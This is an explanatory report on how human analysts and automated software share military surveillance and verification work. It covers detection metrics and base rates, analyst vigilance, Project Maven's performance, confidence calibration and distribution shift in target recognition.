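# Division of labour between human operators and autonomous systems in military surveillance and verification

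## What the work consists of and how performance is measured

Military surveillance is the sustained observation of places, vehicles, ships and people by armed forces and intelligence agencies, mostly through satellites, aircraft, drones and ground sensors. Verification is the subsequent check of whether an object is what it appears to be, or whether a state is keeping an agreement. People once did all the searching and labelling, but software now does a growing share. People review its output, judge what it means and are responsible for what happens next.

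Military organisations usually describe the work as a chain of tasking, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination. Someone asks for coverage of a place, a sensor gathers the data, computers turn the data into usable images, analysts interpret the images, and the result goes to whoever needs it. *On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems in Low-UDR Operations* (Schaffner, 2016) recounts that people traditionally performed every stage, and that electronic systems took on more of the collection and processing during the twentieth century. Interpretation stayed with people for longer.

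### From a satellite pass to a decision

Suppose an intelligence agency suspects that a neighbouring state has moved surface-to-air missiles into a coastal district. A missile site typically has four to six launch pads in a ring or half-ring around a command position (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017, *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*). The launchers are vehicles that move between sites, leave for exercises or sit in sheds nearby, so an image can clearly show a site but no launchers.

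The work starts with collection, which has gaps because a satellite in low orbit cannot hover. It can pass over a given spot about once a day (Defense One, 2025). Companies with several satellites can pass over more often. The head of Maxar, a commercial imaging company, told the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) that the company's newest satellites would allow up to 15 visits a day to some locations.

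Detection is noticing something that may be of interest. An analyst or a program may recognise the ring of pads, or compare today's image with last month's and find fresh earthworks. Classification assigns the object to a broad type, for example by determining that the long vehicle on the pad is a missile launcher rather than a crane or a fuel tanker. Identification establishes exactly what the object is, such as the model of launcher, or whose it is. The detail required depends on the purpose of the work. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former analysis director at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), writes that "tank" or "truck" is often enough for an analyst, but someone choosing targets needs to tell a T-72 tank from a T-90 because the difference has consequences for legality and escalation.

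Next the agency has to track the launcher, which means linking sightings of the same object over time. This is hard when hours separate the images, because a launcher at one site in the morning and a launcher 20 kilometres away in the afternoon may be one vehicle or two. Cueing helps by using the satellite detection to direct another sensor, perhaps a drone or a radar satellite, to the place worth a closer look. The agency also uses the new data for confirmation, which means checking, before anyone acts, that the object is a launcher and not a decoy or a lorry carrying pipes.

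A commander then decides whether to order a strike, reroute aircraft, keep watching or do nothing. Afterwards, analysts look again to assess the result. This assessment matters for all the earlier steps, because an attack on a decoy counts as a success until someone discovers the mistake.

### Two meanings of verification

"Verifying" can refer to two separate jobs. Before a strike, analysts do confirmation, which means establishing what an object is, such as a launcher. Inspectors do compliance verification, which means establishing whether a party is keeping a treaty, a ceasefire or a safeguards agreement, under which a state opens its nuclear material to inspection. A launcher that analysts have confirmed beyond doubt may be legal. To call it a violation, an inspectorate also needs a rule, such as a ceiling on the number of launchers or a zone that must be free of them, and usually a declaration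 by the state to compare with the images. Inspectors often have to show that something is absent too, and one image of empty pads is weak evidence that a site has no launchers when launchers spend part of their time under a roof.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* compares inflatable domes at two suspected missile silo fields, near Yumen and Hami, with identical domes at a known missile training area. The match suggested a connection but did not prove that the same construction was going on underneath. In July 2021, Capella Space imaged one Yumen dome by radar, which revealed the outlines of some structures but little else. Such images can help identify what is under the domes, but images alone cannot establish whether China was entitled to build whatever was there, because that depends on the terms of a treaty.

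### Why machines entered the work

The main reason is the volume of video and images. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Washington research institute CSIS, the United States had more drone cameras recording during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan than trained analysts to watch the video, and some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. Satellites widened the gap. In 2022, Maxar's technology chief gave CSIS an estimate that one person would take 85 years to review the images the company's satellites collect in a day.

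A simple calculation gives a result close to Maxar's estimate. Wyand (2022), a Maxar presentation in *Space Based Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance*, gives the company's capacity at the time as 3.8 million square kilometres a day. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, says an analyst could review about 100 square kilometres as of 2024. If that is a day's work, one analyst would need 38,000 days, or 104 years, to review one day's imagery.

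But the time needed depends heavily on what "review" means. In an experiment by Marcum and colleagues, three students each searched about 94,000 square kilometres of China by eye, looking only for missile sites. They took 60 hours on average, or about 12,500 square kilometres per eight-hour day. At that rate, one person would get through Maxar's daily capacity in about 300 working days. The 85-year figure therefore applies to a thorough reading of everything in the images, and a search for one kind of large, fixed structure is more than a hundred times faster. Even so, keeping up with one company's images would take about 300 people searching for one kind of target.

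The supply of imagery has grown since. Maxar's head put the company's imaging capacity with its new satellites at more than 6 million square kilometres a day. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA expects that the amount of imagery and other location data it receives may triple within five to ten years.

The volume of surveillance data created a need for automation, but earlier systems were not good enough to meet it. Pierson describes the automatic target recognition of the 1980s and 1990s as brittle because changes in weather, lighting or terrain disrupted it. Deep learning, in which a neural network learns visual features from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules, made automation more practical.

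Project Maven is a US programme that began in 2017 to apply AI to military imagery, at first to drone video. Maven Smart System is a software platform that grew out of the programme and was built mainly by the company Palantir. It combines detections from Maven's models with many other data feeds on one map, where users check the information and act on it. The platform is a decision support system, meaning software that presents, ranks or recommends but leaves the decision to a person.

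The Maven Smart System had over 100,000 users in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January, according to a Pentagon official quoted by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The department's AI chief told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Adamowski (2026), in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, reports that Poland has since bought it too. User numbers do not measure how much searching the software does, however. Pierson, who wants machine-first detection to become the default, complains that US analysts still scan most imagery by hand, based on information that runs to January 2026.

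### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

The Missouri experiment is old, and its reviewers were mostly students without professional training as analysts, but its counts are still useful because they are small enough to follow by hand. Marcum and colleagues trained a neural network on 94 Chinese missile sites and ran it over 88,643 square kilometres of the south-eastern coast, an area with 16 sites that were not in the training data. The network scored small, overlapping squares of imagery. A second program grouped neighbouring hits into a list of 2,079 candidate sites, and six people reviewed the list, accepting or rejecting each candidate. Three others had already searched the area without the software.

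| Who searched | Sites found | Sites missed | False reports | Recall | Precision | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, before human review | 15 | 1 | 2,064 | 94% | 0.7% | 0.15% |
| Most accurate person without software | 15 | 1 | 0 | 94% | 100% | 0 |
| Least accurate person without software | 12 | 4 | 2 | 75% | 86% | under 0.001% |
| Each of two experienced reviewers with software | 15 | 1 | 0 | 94% | 100% | 0 |
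| Least accurate novice with software | 11 | 5 | 1 | 69% | 92% | under 0.001% |

Recall is the share of real targets that a searcher finds: 15 of 16 for the software. Precision is the share of reported targets that are real, here 15 of 2,079. The false alarm rate is the share of empty or harmless scenes that a searcher wrongly reports, and it requires a decision about what counts as a scene. Cut into squares 256 metres wide, the area has about 1.35 million of them, of which the software wrongly reported 2,064. (The people without software covered slightly more ground, with the same 16 sites in it.)

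These figures are all correct, but they give very different impressions. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the software correctly classifies 99.8% of empty squares, even though more than 99 in every 100 candidates it lists for review are wrong.

The base rate, which is how common the thing sought is in the data, accounts for the difference. Only about one square in 85,000 held a site. With recall R, false alarm rate F and base rate B, precision works out as:

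R × B ÷ (R × B + F × (1 − B))

When B is tiny, false alarms from empty ground far outnumber the real finds. If the same software, with the same recall and false alarm rate, were used in a district where one square in 100 holds a site, its precision would rise from 0.7% to 86%. Test scores can be misleading for the same reason. The network reached an average accuracy of 98.2% on test images, but one in five of those images showed a missile site, a much higher proportion than on any stretch of coastline.

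A searcher can also accept more false alarms to miss fewer targets, or the reverse. The network gave each square a confidence score, and Marcum and colleagues set the threshold for a detection at 99%. They rejected a threshold of 50% because it would have produced too many false reports for a practical search. Raising a threshold removes false alarms, but eventually it removes real targets too. Human analysts also have thresholds, although nobody can read them directly. An analyst who has just been blamed for missing a launcher will tend to report more doubtful shapes, and more of those reports will be wrong.

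Searchers also differ in skill. The weakest of the three unaided students missed more sites than the best one and made more false reports, and a change of threshold cannot explain both. That student was worse at telling missile sites from other things, or looked less carefully. Comparing two searchers on recall or precision alone does not show whether they differ in skill or in threshold, since either figure can improve at the expense of the other.

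The right threshold depends on the consequences of an error at that stage. The novices in the experiment spent a little over a second on each candidate, so a false one wasted very little time, while a site missing from the list was missed altogether. This favours a generous threshold in a search. A false alarm is much more serious just before a strike, because it can kill people who had nothing to do with any missile.

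### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop needs a person to approve each action, while one with a human on the loop acts under the supervision of a person who can stop it. The terms are common in weapons policy, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to the categories of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. A weapon with a human in the loop engages only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon with a human on the loop has operators who can monitor and halt its engagements. A weapon with a human out of the loop selects and engages targets with no further human intervention.

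Approval in this sense covers the choice of target, not every movement afterwards, so a guided missile that steers itself to a target the operator chose still counts as in the loop. In 2016, the only on-the-loop weapons Schaffner knew of were defences against incoming missiles and rockets, where a person could not react in time. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means.

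Surveillance fits these categories awkwardly. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so on its face it does not cover a program that labels satellite images, even if a label starts the process that ends in a strike. In a search, the important action may also be discarding something. The reviewers in the Missouri experiment were in the loop for all 2,079 candidates, since nothing became a reported site without their approval. They were not in the loop for the remaining 99.85% of the ground, which contained one of the 16 real sites. The network had detected that site with a confidence of 99.999%, but the grouping program discarded it because it was an isolated hit. All six reviewers therefore missed it, including the two who made no mistakes of their own.

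## Searching more imagery than people can watch

Human searchers miss targets for different reasons than the software in the Missouri experiment did. Their attention fades over a long watch, and they are more likely to overlook things that seldom appear. Both weaknesses matter in surveillance, where an operator may watch a road for hours before a vehicle appears.

### How long people can keep watching

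Research on the subject began with radar. During the Second World War, British aircrew on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips produced by German submarines. The crews were well trained and had every reason to pay attention, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

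Mackworth built a test about as monotonous as watching the radar screen. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a 6-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface, one step a second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 movements, it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Participants watched for one hour, for two hours, or for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

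Detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent within the first half hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. The half-hour break restored it completely. Mackworth also told some participants to wait for telephone instructions while they watched. They did worse overall, but improved sharply when a call after an hour encouraged them to try harder. The encouragement itself may have had little to do with the improvement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that Mackworth could reduce the decline by interrupting people or giving them feedback on their performance, but that urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

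Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Tired observers may become worse at telling a signal from its background, or they may see as well as before but raise their threshold, wanting more evidence before they report anything. They may also stop looking for a while because they daydream, glance away or doze. Klein and Feltmate point out that these explanations are hard to separate, because someone who is not looking reports neither real signals nor false ones. The resulting counts of correct and false reports look much like those produced by a higher threshold combined with poorer perception.

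Watching a pointer on a blank surface is also duller than most military jobs, and people at work usually get breaks and have other tasks. The National Academies describe experiments in which observers monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours. The observers' performance hardly declined, although they missed signals throughout.

*Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) tested 22 US soldiers in a drone simulator. The soldiers watched a map on a tablet, pressing one key when a symbol changed and another when a hostile symbol appeared. Each soldier did two hours at four events a minute and two hours at 19. At the slower pace, accuracy fell from about 92% in the first 15 minutes to 88% in the next 15 and roughly 80% after that. At the faster pace, accuracy averaged about 91% and did not decline significantly.

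The soldiers were not drone operators, and the statistical evidence is weak. An analysis of both paces together found no significant effect, and the decline at the slow pace was only borderline significant when analysed separately. The possible decline is still worrying, because four events a minute is probably busier than much real surveillance, and Kelley and colleagues note that drone operators often work eight-hour shifts.

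Wohleber et al. (2019) had a larger sample, but all 131 participants were students. They supervised four simulated drones for two hours. In the harder of two image tasks, software marked tanks as enemies and the student had to check the marks before authorising a strike. Enemy and friendly tanks differed only slightly in dimensions and gun length. Among students whose software was right 60% of the time, accuracy held fairly steady for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when they could see the drones nearing the end of their routes. The decline was milder among students whose software was right 87% of the time. Performance on an easier task, counting green diamonds on a map, showed less of a lasting decline.

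Attention therefore seems to last somewhat longer in varied work than in Mackworth's test, but not nearly a whole shift. The work is also unpleasant. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a study in which 48% of sensor operators on the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, described their stress as high. The main causes included long hours, changing shifts and the "mind numbing" task of watching sensor feeds.

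### Why people miss rare targets

Even fresh, attentive searchers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the share missed rose from 10% to 30–40% or more when researchers made targets rarer and changed nothing else. False alarms usually fall at the same time, which suggests that people can still tell targets from other things but are more reluctant to report one. They may also give up each search sooner.

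Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* compares how radiologists judged the same breast cancers in two settings. When only 1% of cases contained cancer, the radiologists missed tumours that they found when half the cases did. The settings also differed in another way, because the first looked like ordinary clinical work and the second was obviously an experiment. But doctors would presumably try harder with patients they believe to be real, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation for the missed tumours.

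The effect also applies to rare kinds of target among common ones. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in simulated X-rays of luggage. Players found the 30 rarest items only 27% of the time, against 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, according to Medical Xpress (2013). Half the bags contained a forbidden item, so players had good reason to keep looking. An analyst who reports lorries all day could similarly miss a type of launcher that appears once a year.

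Searching video is even harder. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* reports experiments in which people found 52% of targets in still displays and 40% in moving ones. Their detection rate was about five percentage points lower when targets were rare, and they found only 37% of rare targets in moving displays. Movement may therefore be a bigger problem than rarity for people watching drone footage.

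It is unclear how strongly rarity affects military analysts. In several experiments reviewed by Caruso and colleagues, the effect appeared only when people learned after each judgement whether they had been right. Most of this feedback confirmed that nothing was there, which taught people to expect nothing. Analysts seldom get such prompt feedback, but neither do radiologists, who still missed more of the rare cancers.

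Feedback can also make people more willing to report targets in sparse images, as it did when they first saw short bursts of images with many targets, each followed by the correct answer. An agency could do the same by slipping known targets into an analyst's queue. Success is far from certain, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, describes the low-prevalence effect as particularly stubborn.

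A neural network has neither weakness. Its threshold stays where its operators set it, so it applies the same standard to the last square of a coastline as to the first, however many empty squares came between. It makes other mistakes, especially under distribution shift, when the images it processes differ from those it was trained on. But its consistency over long, mostly empty searches is a good reason to have software search the images first.

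### How automated search works

Pierson identifies detecting change and monitoring objects over time as the two main functions of computer vision in this work. Cueing connects these functions to other sensors and to people.

Change detection compares new imagery with a baseline, a record of how a place normally looks. The software first lines up the new image with earlier ones so that each pixel covers the same patch of ground. An error of a few pixels can make the edge of every building look like a change. Next it corrects for differences in sunlight, season and camera angle. It then compares the images, either pixel by pixel or by comparing the objects that a neural network has found in each. Finally it filters out changes that are too small or of no interest, such as moving shadows and harvested fields, and sends the rest to an analyst.

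A baseline built from many images works better than a single earlier image. If a barracks car park fills up every Monday, a full car park does not warrant an alert on a Monday but may warrant one on a Sunday night. However, the method misses a launcher that was already there when the baseline began, because it is treated as part of the normal scene, and one that arrives and leaves between two satellite passes, because it appears in neither image.

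Tracking software links detections of an object across successive video frames. It predicts the object's position in the next frame from its recent speed and direction, then looks for a detection nearby. It extends the track if it finds one and ends the track if it finds none for long enough. A detection that fits no existing track starts a new one. Typical errors from this procedure can include swapping the labels of two similar trucks that pass close together and treating a truck that stopped under a bridge as a new vehicle when it reappears.

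Longer gaps make the matching much harder. A ship sailing at 15 knots can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its last position after an hour, an area of about 2,400 square kilometres. After six hours the area is about 87,000 square kilometres and may contain many similar ships. Most large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which narrows the search, but a crew can switch the transmitter off or broadcast a false position.

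Cueing can close such gaps. A radar satellite might cover a wide stretch of sea and pick up a ship that is not broadcasting. Software then predicts the ship's position and requests a picture from a satellite with a sharper camera, and a person examines the result. In Pierson's example, a container ship showed signs of possibly suspicious activity, and an automated cueing system then kept it under continuous observation, so people had less need to search for it by hand.

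China uses these methods together in the South China Sea. According to Pierson, its systems combine satellite images, AIS signals and coastal sensors to establish how vessels normally behave around disputed reefs and islands. They then flag departures from the pattern, such as a ship that loiters, a group that changes formation or new construction on a reef. The systems' main purpose is to give earlier warning and show people where to look, so they can be useful without classifying every vessel correctly.

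On land, Israeli forces use automated detection to direct analysts to movement near known military infrastructure and to changes at suspected facilities. The analysts then check the finding, identify exactly what the object is, which is harder than detecting it, and work out what the finding means. Both accounts rest on open-source reporting and do not cover how often the software is wrong. Pierson also favours much wider adoption, so they are better evidence of how the militaries use the software than of its accuracy.

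### Maven in Somalia and since

Project Maven, an early American attempt, went badly at first. The Pentagon approved it in April 2017 and wanted its software in the field by the end of the year. The team met the deadline by sending algorithms to Somalia to detect objects in drone video. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the programme, writes that the special operations troops there found the software useless and disconnected it.

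With help from a contractor, the troops later found that the models could sometimes help them spot people and vehicles. During a live US raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. But more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

A precision below 50% is annoying in live video, where each false box distracts operators from something else, and this helps explain why busy operators would unplug the system. The same precision would be very good in a search of a whole coastline, where the Missouri network had a precision of 0.7%. The case of the hidden person shows that software can catch what several people miss, but one success does not indicate recall, because it leaves out the people whom both the algorithm and the screeners overlooked.

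More recent figures come mostly from NGA, the agency that runs the imagery side of Maven. In Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*, NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, credits computer vision with helping analysts sort through 40% more imagery in a year. Repeated yearly, that gain would more than keep up with the fastest growth NGA expects in its incoming data, a tripling in five years, or about 25% a year. But "sorted through" can mean anything from a careful reading to a glance at the software's alerts, and the figure does not measure how many targets the analysts found or missed.

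Whitworth also gave figures for time and staff, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (May 2025). During an exercise, one targeting cell, a team that selects and processes targets, went from sensing to engagement in minutes instead of hours. Another, with 20 people at Fort Bragg, matched or exceeded the performance of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These comparisons cover the whole process up to a strike, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from faster searching. An exercise is also easier than a war, and the comparison with 2003 includes two decades of improvements in sensors and communications.

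### What happens to 50 launchers in 100,000 tiles

A hypothetical example shows what a combined team gains and loses. Suppose an agency cuts its satellite images of a region into 100,000 square tiles, of which 50 contain a missile launcher, a base rate of 0.05%. The software flags 90% of the tiles with launchers (its recall) and 1% of the tiles without them (its false alarm rate). A reviewer then checks the flagged tiles and accepts 95% of the real launchers and 5% of the false alarms.

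| Stage | Tiles with a launcher | Tiles without | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 50 | 99,950 | | |
| Reported by the software | 45 | about 1,000 | 4% | 90% |
| Accepted by the reviewer | about 43 | about 50 | 46% | 86% |

The software finds 45 launchers but also reports 1% of 99,950 empty tiles, so only about one report in 23 is real. The reviewer, who makes the right decision 95% of the time, rejects 950 of the false reports and two of the real ones. More than half of the accepted reports are still wrong, so anyone planning a strike would need further confirmation.

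At the pace of the novices in the Missouri experiment, a little over a second per image, one person would need about 30 hours to look at every tile but only about 20 minutes to look at the software's reports. The shorter task would also end before the person's attention had declined very far. Military analysts would probably take much longer over each image, but the ratio between the two times would be the same.

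The software also makes targets less rare for the reviewer, who sees a launcher in about 4% of tiles instead of 0.05%. That is still within the 1% to 30% range that Caruso and colleagues count as low in the experiments, so the reviewer may accept fewer than the assumed 95% of real launchers. If the reviewer missed 30–40% of them, as people did in some of those experiments, they would accept only 27 to 32 of the original 50. The result would also depend on how much reviewers trust the alerts.

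No reviewer can recover the five launchers that the software did not flag, just as none could recover the site that the Missouri software discarded, so even perfect reviewing would leave recall at 90%. Reviewers also cannot tell that any launchers are missing, because the queue would show them the same 45 whether the region held 45 or 50.

Spot checks of the discarded tiles work poorly when targets are this rare. The software discards about 98,955 tiles, of which five contain a launcher. Examining 1,000 of these tiles at random would nearly double the reviewer's workload and give about a 5% chance of seeing even one missed launcher.

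The agency could instead lower the software's threshold. Suppose this raised recall to 98% and the false alarm rate to 5%. The software would flag 49 launchers and about 5,000 empty tiles. If the reviewer accepted both kinds at the same rates as before, the agency would end up with about 47 launchers and 250 false reports. It would find four more launchers, but it would have nearly five times as many tiles to review and 200 more false reports to check.

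Imaging the same ground again, with a different sensor or on a different day, may find the missing launchers with fewer extra reports. How well this works depends on why the software missed them. A launcher hidden by cloud in one image may be visible in the next, and radar can image through cloud. But if the training data did not include that type of launcher, the same software is likely to keep missing it, even on clear days.

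## Identifying what has been found

Once an object has been detected, it still has to be identified. The best-known comparison of people and software at this task comes from *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, a Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson from February 2024. In US military tests, analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time and the Maven software about 60%, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven thus made about two and a half times as many errors. Its training images were heavily skewed towards deserts, and it did worse in other environments.

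Later accounts differ on what the tests measured. Tech Brew describes correct identification as not mistaking a truck for a tree, which is closer to classification. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) gives 60% as the accuracy for recognising a tank in good weather and adds that it dropped to 30% in snow. A 60% score would be poor for telling trucks from trees, but more respectable for picking out tanks from far above.

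It is also unclear how many images the tests used, which sensors took them, and whether the analysts and the software were given the same ones. The 60% could mean that Maven missed 40% of the objects or that it found them all and mislabelled 40%. Having any figure for human analysts was unusual. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no human baseline to compare them with.

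The software was changing too. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the 18th Airborne Corps refined Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simple simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. The 60% figure therefore describes one version of Maven's recognition models from almost three years ago, not the whole platform.

### How a recogniser produces a label and a score

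A recogniser usually starts with a rectangle cut from a larger image around a detection and resizes it to a fixed grid, often 224 by 224 pixels. A neural network passes the pixels through many layers of arithmetic. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to combinations of patterns, such as a row of road wheels or a long barrel. The network then produces a list of numbers that describes the object. It compares this list with each label it was trained on and gives each label a raw score.

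Raw scores have no fixed scale, so many recognisers convert them into shares that add up to 1. The confidence score of a label with raw score z is:

e^z ÷ (the sum of e^z over all labels)

Suppose a vehicle gets a raw score of 5 for "T-72", 2.5 for "T-90" and 1 for "truck". The confidence scores are then 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the software reports a T-72.

A score of 0.91 for "T-72" only compares that label with the others on the list, so it does not mean the label has a 91% chance of being right. Deleting "T-90" from the list would raise the score to 0.98, even with the same image. If the vehicle is a T-80, which is not on the list, the scores still add up to 1, so a wrong label may get a high score.

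The choice of labels matters even more for vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. One widely used family, CLIP, converts images and phrases into lists of numbers that can be compared. A user types possible labels, and the model picks the one that best matches the image. Researchers call this zero-shot recognition because the model needs no labelled examples for the new task. Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, found that changing the keywords given to a detector of this general kind changed its confidence scores for the same image, which made it hard to choose a threshold for discarding doubtful results.

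To check the scores, testers can count how many of the labels that scored about 0.9 were correct. The recogniser is well calibrated at that level if 90% were, and overconfident if only 70% were. A common remedy is to divide all the raw scores by a constant chosen on a separate set of images. Dividing by 2 in the example above would lower the T-72's score from 0.91 to 0.70. Calibration does not change the ranking, so the label stays the same. The scores therefore better reflect how often the labels are correct, but the recogniser is no more accurate. The correction is reliable only for images similar to those used to choose the constant.

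In the Missouri search for missile sites, the network's confidence scores greatly overstated how often it was correct. Every square it listed had scored at least 99%, so someone who treated the scores as probabilities would have expected about 2,060 missile sites on the list. The list contained only 15 because very few of the squares searched had a missile site.

Pierson writes that military users have limited doctrine for handling confidence scores or for conveying a machine's uncertainty in an analyst's finished report. A "probable T-72" in a report could therefore be based on a calibrated score, an uncalibrated one or an analyst's own impression.

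### What tests since 2025 have found

Official statements contain little to compare with the 84%. NGA says Maven distinguishes objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". The agency has also begun to accredit models against formal criteria, with a standard "model card" for each. When MeriTalk reported on the scheme, two models had passed, including one from Maven. Accreditation shows that a model met the agency's standard, but outsiders would need the scores to compare the model with an analyst.

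Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested how well several vision-language models could identify military vehicles without extra training (*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, 2025). They collected about 50 photographs of each of 18 vehicle types. Random guessing would identify under 6% correctly. The original CLIP models identified 31% to 35% correctly, while two newer models with better training data reached 81% and 88.5%.

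The best of these scores is higher than the Army analysts' 84%, but the two figures are not comparable. The photographs came from public sources and mostly showed a sharp, centred vehicle, which is much easier to recognise than a blurred shape seen from a drone. Nobody tested people on the same photographs. *Beyond Benchmarks*, by another TNO team (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that some of them may also have been in the models' original training data.

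Alblas and colleagues took the model that had scored 81% and tested it on 289 images of vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The labels were broader than before, such as "military truck" or "self-propelled artillery", which should have made the task easier. The model got 81% right in one video and 88% in another, but only 45% in the third. They attributed the variation to video quality. The sample is small, but the results show that a single accuracy figure can be a poor guide to how well a model will do on another video.

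General-purpose AI models can also interpret overhead images, with mixed results. *A Benchmark for Ultra-High-Resolution Remote Sensing MLLMs* (2025) found GPT-5 the best overall when models could choose from a list of answers. When the same questions had no answer options, every model scored below 50 on perception. The open-ended version is closer to an analyst's work, since an analyst identifying an unknown vehicle has no short list of answers to choose from.

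Radar images are harder for these models because they look little like the photographs the models were mostly trained on. In *FUSAR-KLIP* (2025), GPT-5 scored between 28 and 67 depending on the kind of question, and Gemini 3 between 21 and 71. Counting targets was the worst or nearly the worst task for both. Both also did much worse than a specialised model, but the paper was presenting that model, so the comparison may favour it. Still, *SARChat-Bench-2M* (2025), which tested 16 models on radar images, found a similar gap between easy and hard tasks. The larger models were very good at naming an object's class, but accuracy was only 40% to 63% when models had to describe its features in detail.

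The newest models are better, but they still struggle with real photographs. *MarrBench* (November 2026) tested ten models on classic vision tasks, none of them military. All ten did worse on real images than on computer-generated ones. The highest-scoring model, Gemini 4 Argon, averaged 73.8 on computer-generated images and 40.8 on real ones. The real-image tasks may have been harder in other ways, but the gap is a reason to doubt claims based only on simulated battlefields.

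Published scores can also be too high because the test data resembles the training data. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (2026) lists benchmarks of overhead imagery that may share images with the models' training data. One benchmark reuses images from an older collection, so a model trained on that collection may be tested on images from its training data, even if the labels are new.

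MSTAR, a set of radar images that researchers have long used to test vehicle recognition, has a related problem. In the version described by *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), all 299 training images and all 274 test images of a T-72 show the same tank, serial number A64. The training images were taken from 17 degrees and the test images from 15 degrees. A high score therefore shows that a recogniser can recognise tank A64 from a slightly different angle, but it is much weaker evidence that it would recognise another T-72 with different equipment, parked under trees.

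### Unfamiliar weather and terrain

Maven's algorithms eventually became good enough in desert conditions, but their accuracy dropped to 30% or lower in the Philippines, Manson told The Wire China. The objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, where snow lay on the ground in early 2022, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms could not reliably recognise tanks and could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were useless for assessing damage.

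These are all cases of distribution shift. A network learns whatever separates the labels in its training images, which may include the background as well as the object. If nearly every tank in the training data stands on sand, the network can do well by relying partly on the colour of sand, and nobody will notice until it has to classify a tank on snow.

The usual fix is to retrain the model on new images. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson explains that the Americans collected satellite pictures of the Russian column heading for Kyiv and had contractors retrain the algorithms, sometimes overnight. The scores began to recover, but retraining took time. An army that waits for the enemy's tanks to appear before training software to recognise them will lack reliable software in the opening days of a war.

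Collecting images in advance helps identification only to a limited extent. From 2023, the United States gathered many images of Chinese ships, and by 2025 it could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. Manson reports that its accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. On drone boats with only one camera, even a drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

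An experiment with landmines gives a clearer measurement of distribution shift because it tested the same models twice. Researchers at Binghamton University trained software to find the PFM-1, a small scatterable mine, in photographs taken by low-flying drones. They first tested it in the usual way, on images from the same dataset as the training images, and then on photographs they had collected separately. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing*, gives the results:

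| Training images | Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines only | Original dataset | 57% | 93% |
| Mines only | Separate collection | 74% | 24% |
| Mines and everyday objects | Original dataset | 94% | 85% |
| Mines and everyday objects | Separate collection | 80% | 14% |

The first model's rise in precision is perhaps the most worrying result. For every 100 mines, the model would make about 163 reports in the original test, 93 of them correct, and about 32 in the separate test, 24 of them correct. A person who checked only the reports would see fewer false alarms and could easily conclude that the software had improved, even though it was missing 76 mines instead of 7.

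A small plastic mine in grass is harder to see than a tank, so these losses in accuracy may differ for military vehicles. Such losses are common, however. Rock-Torcivia cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, 81% of which became less accurate on external data.

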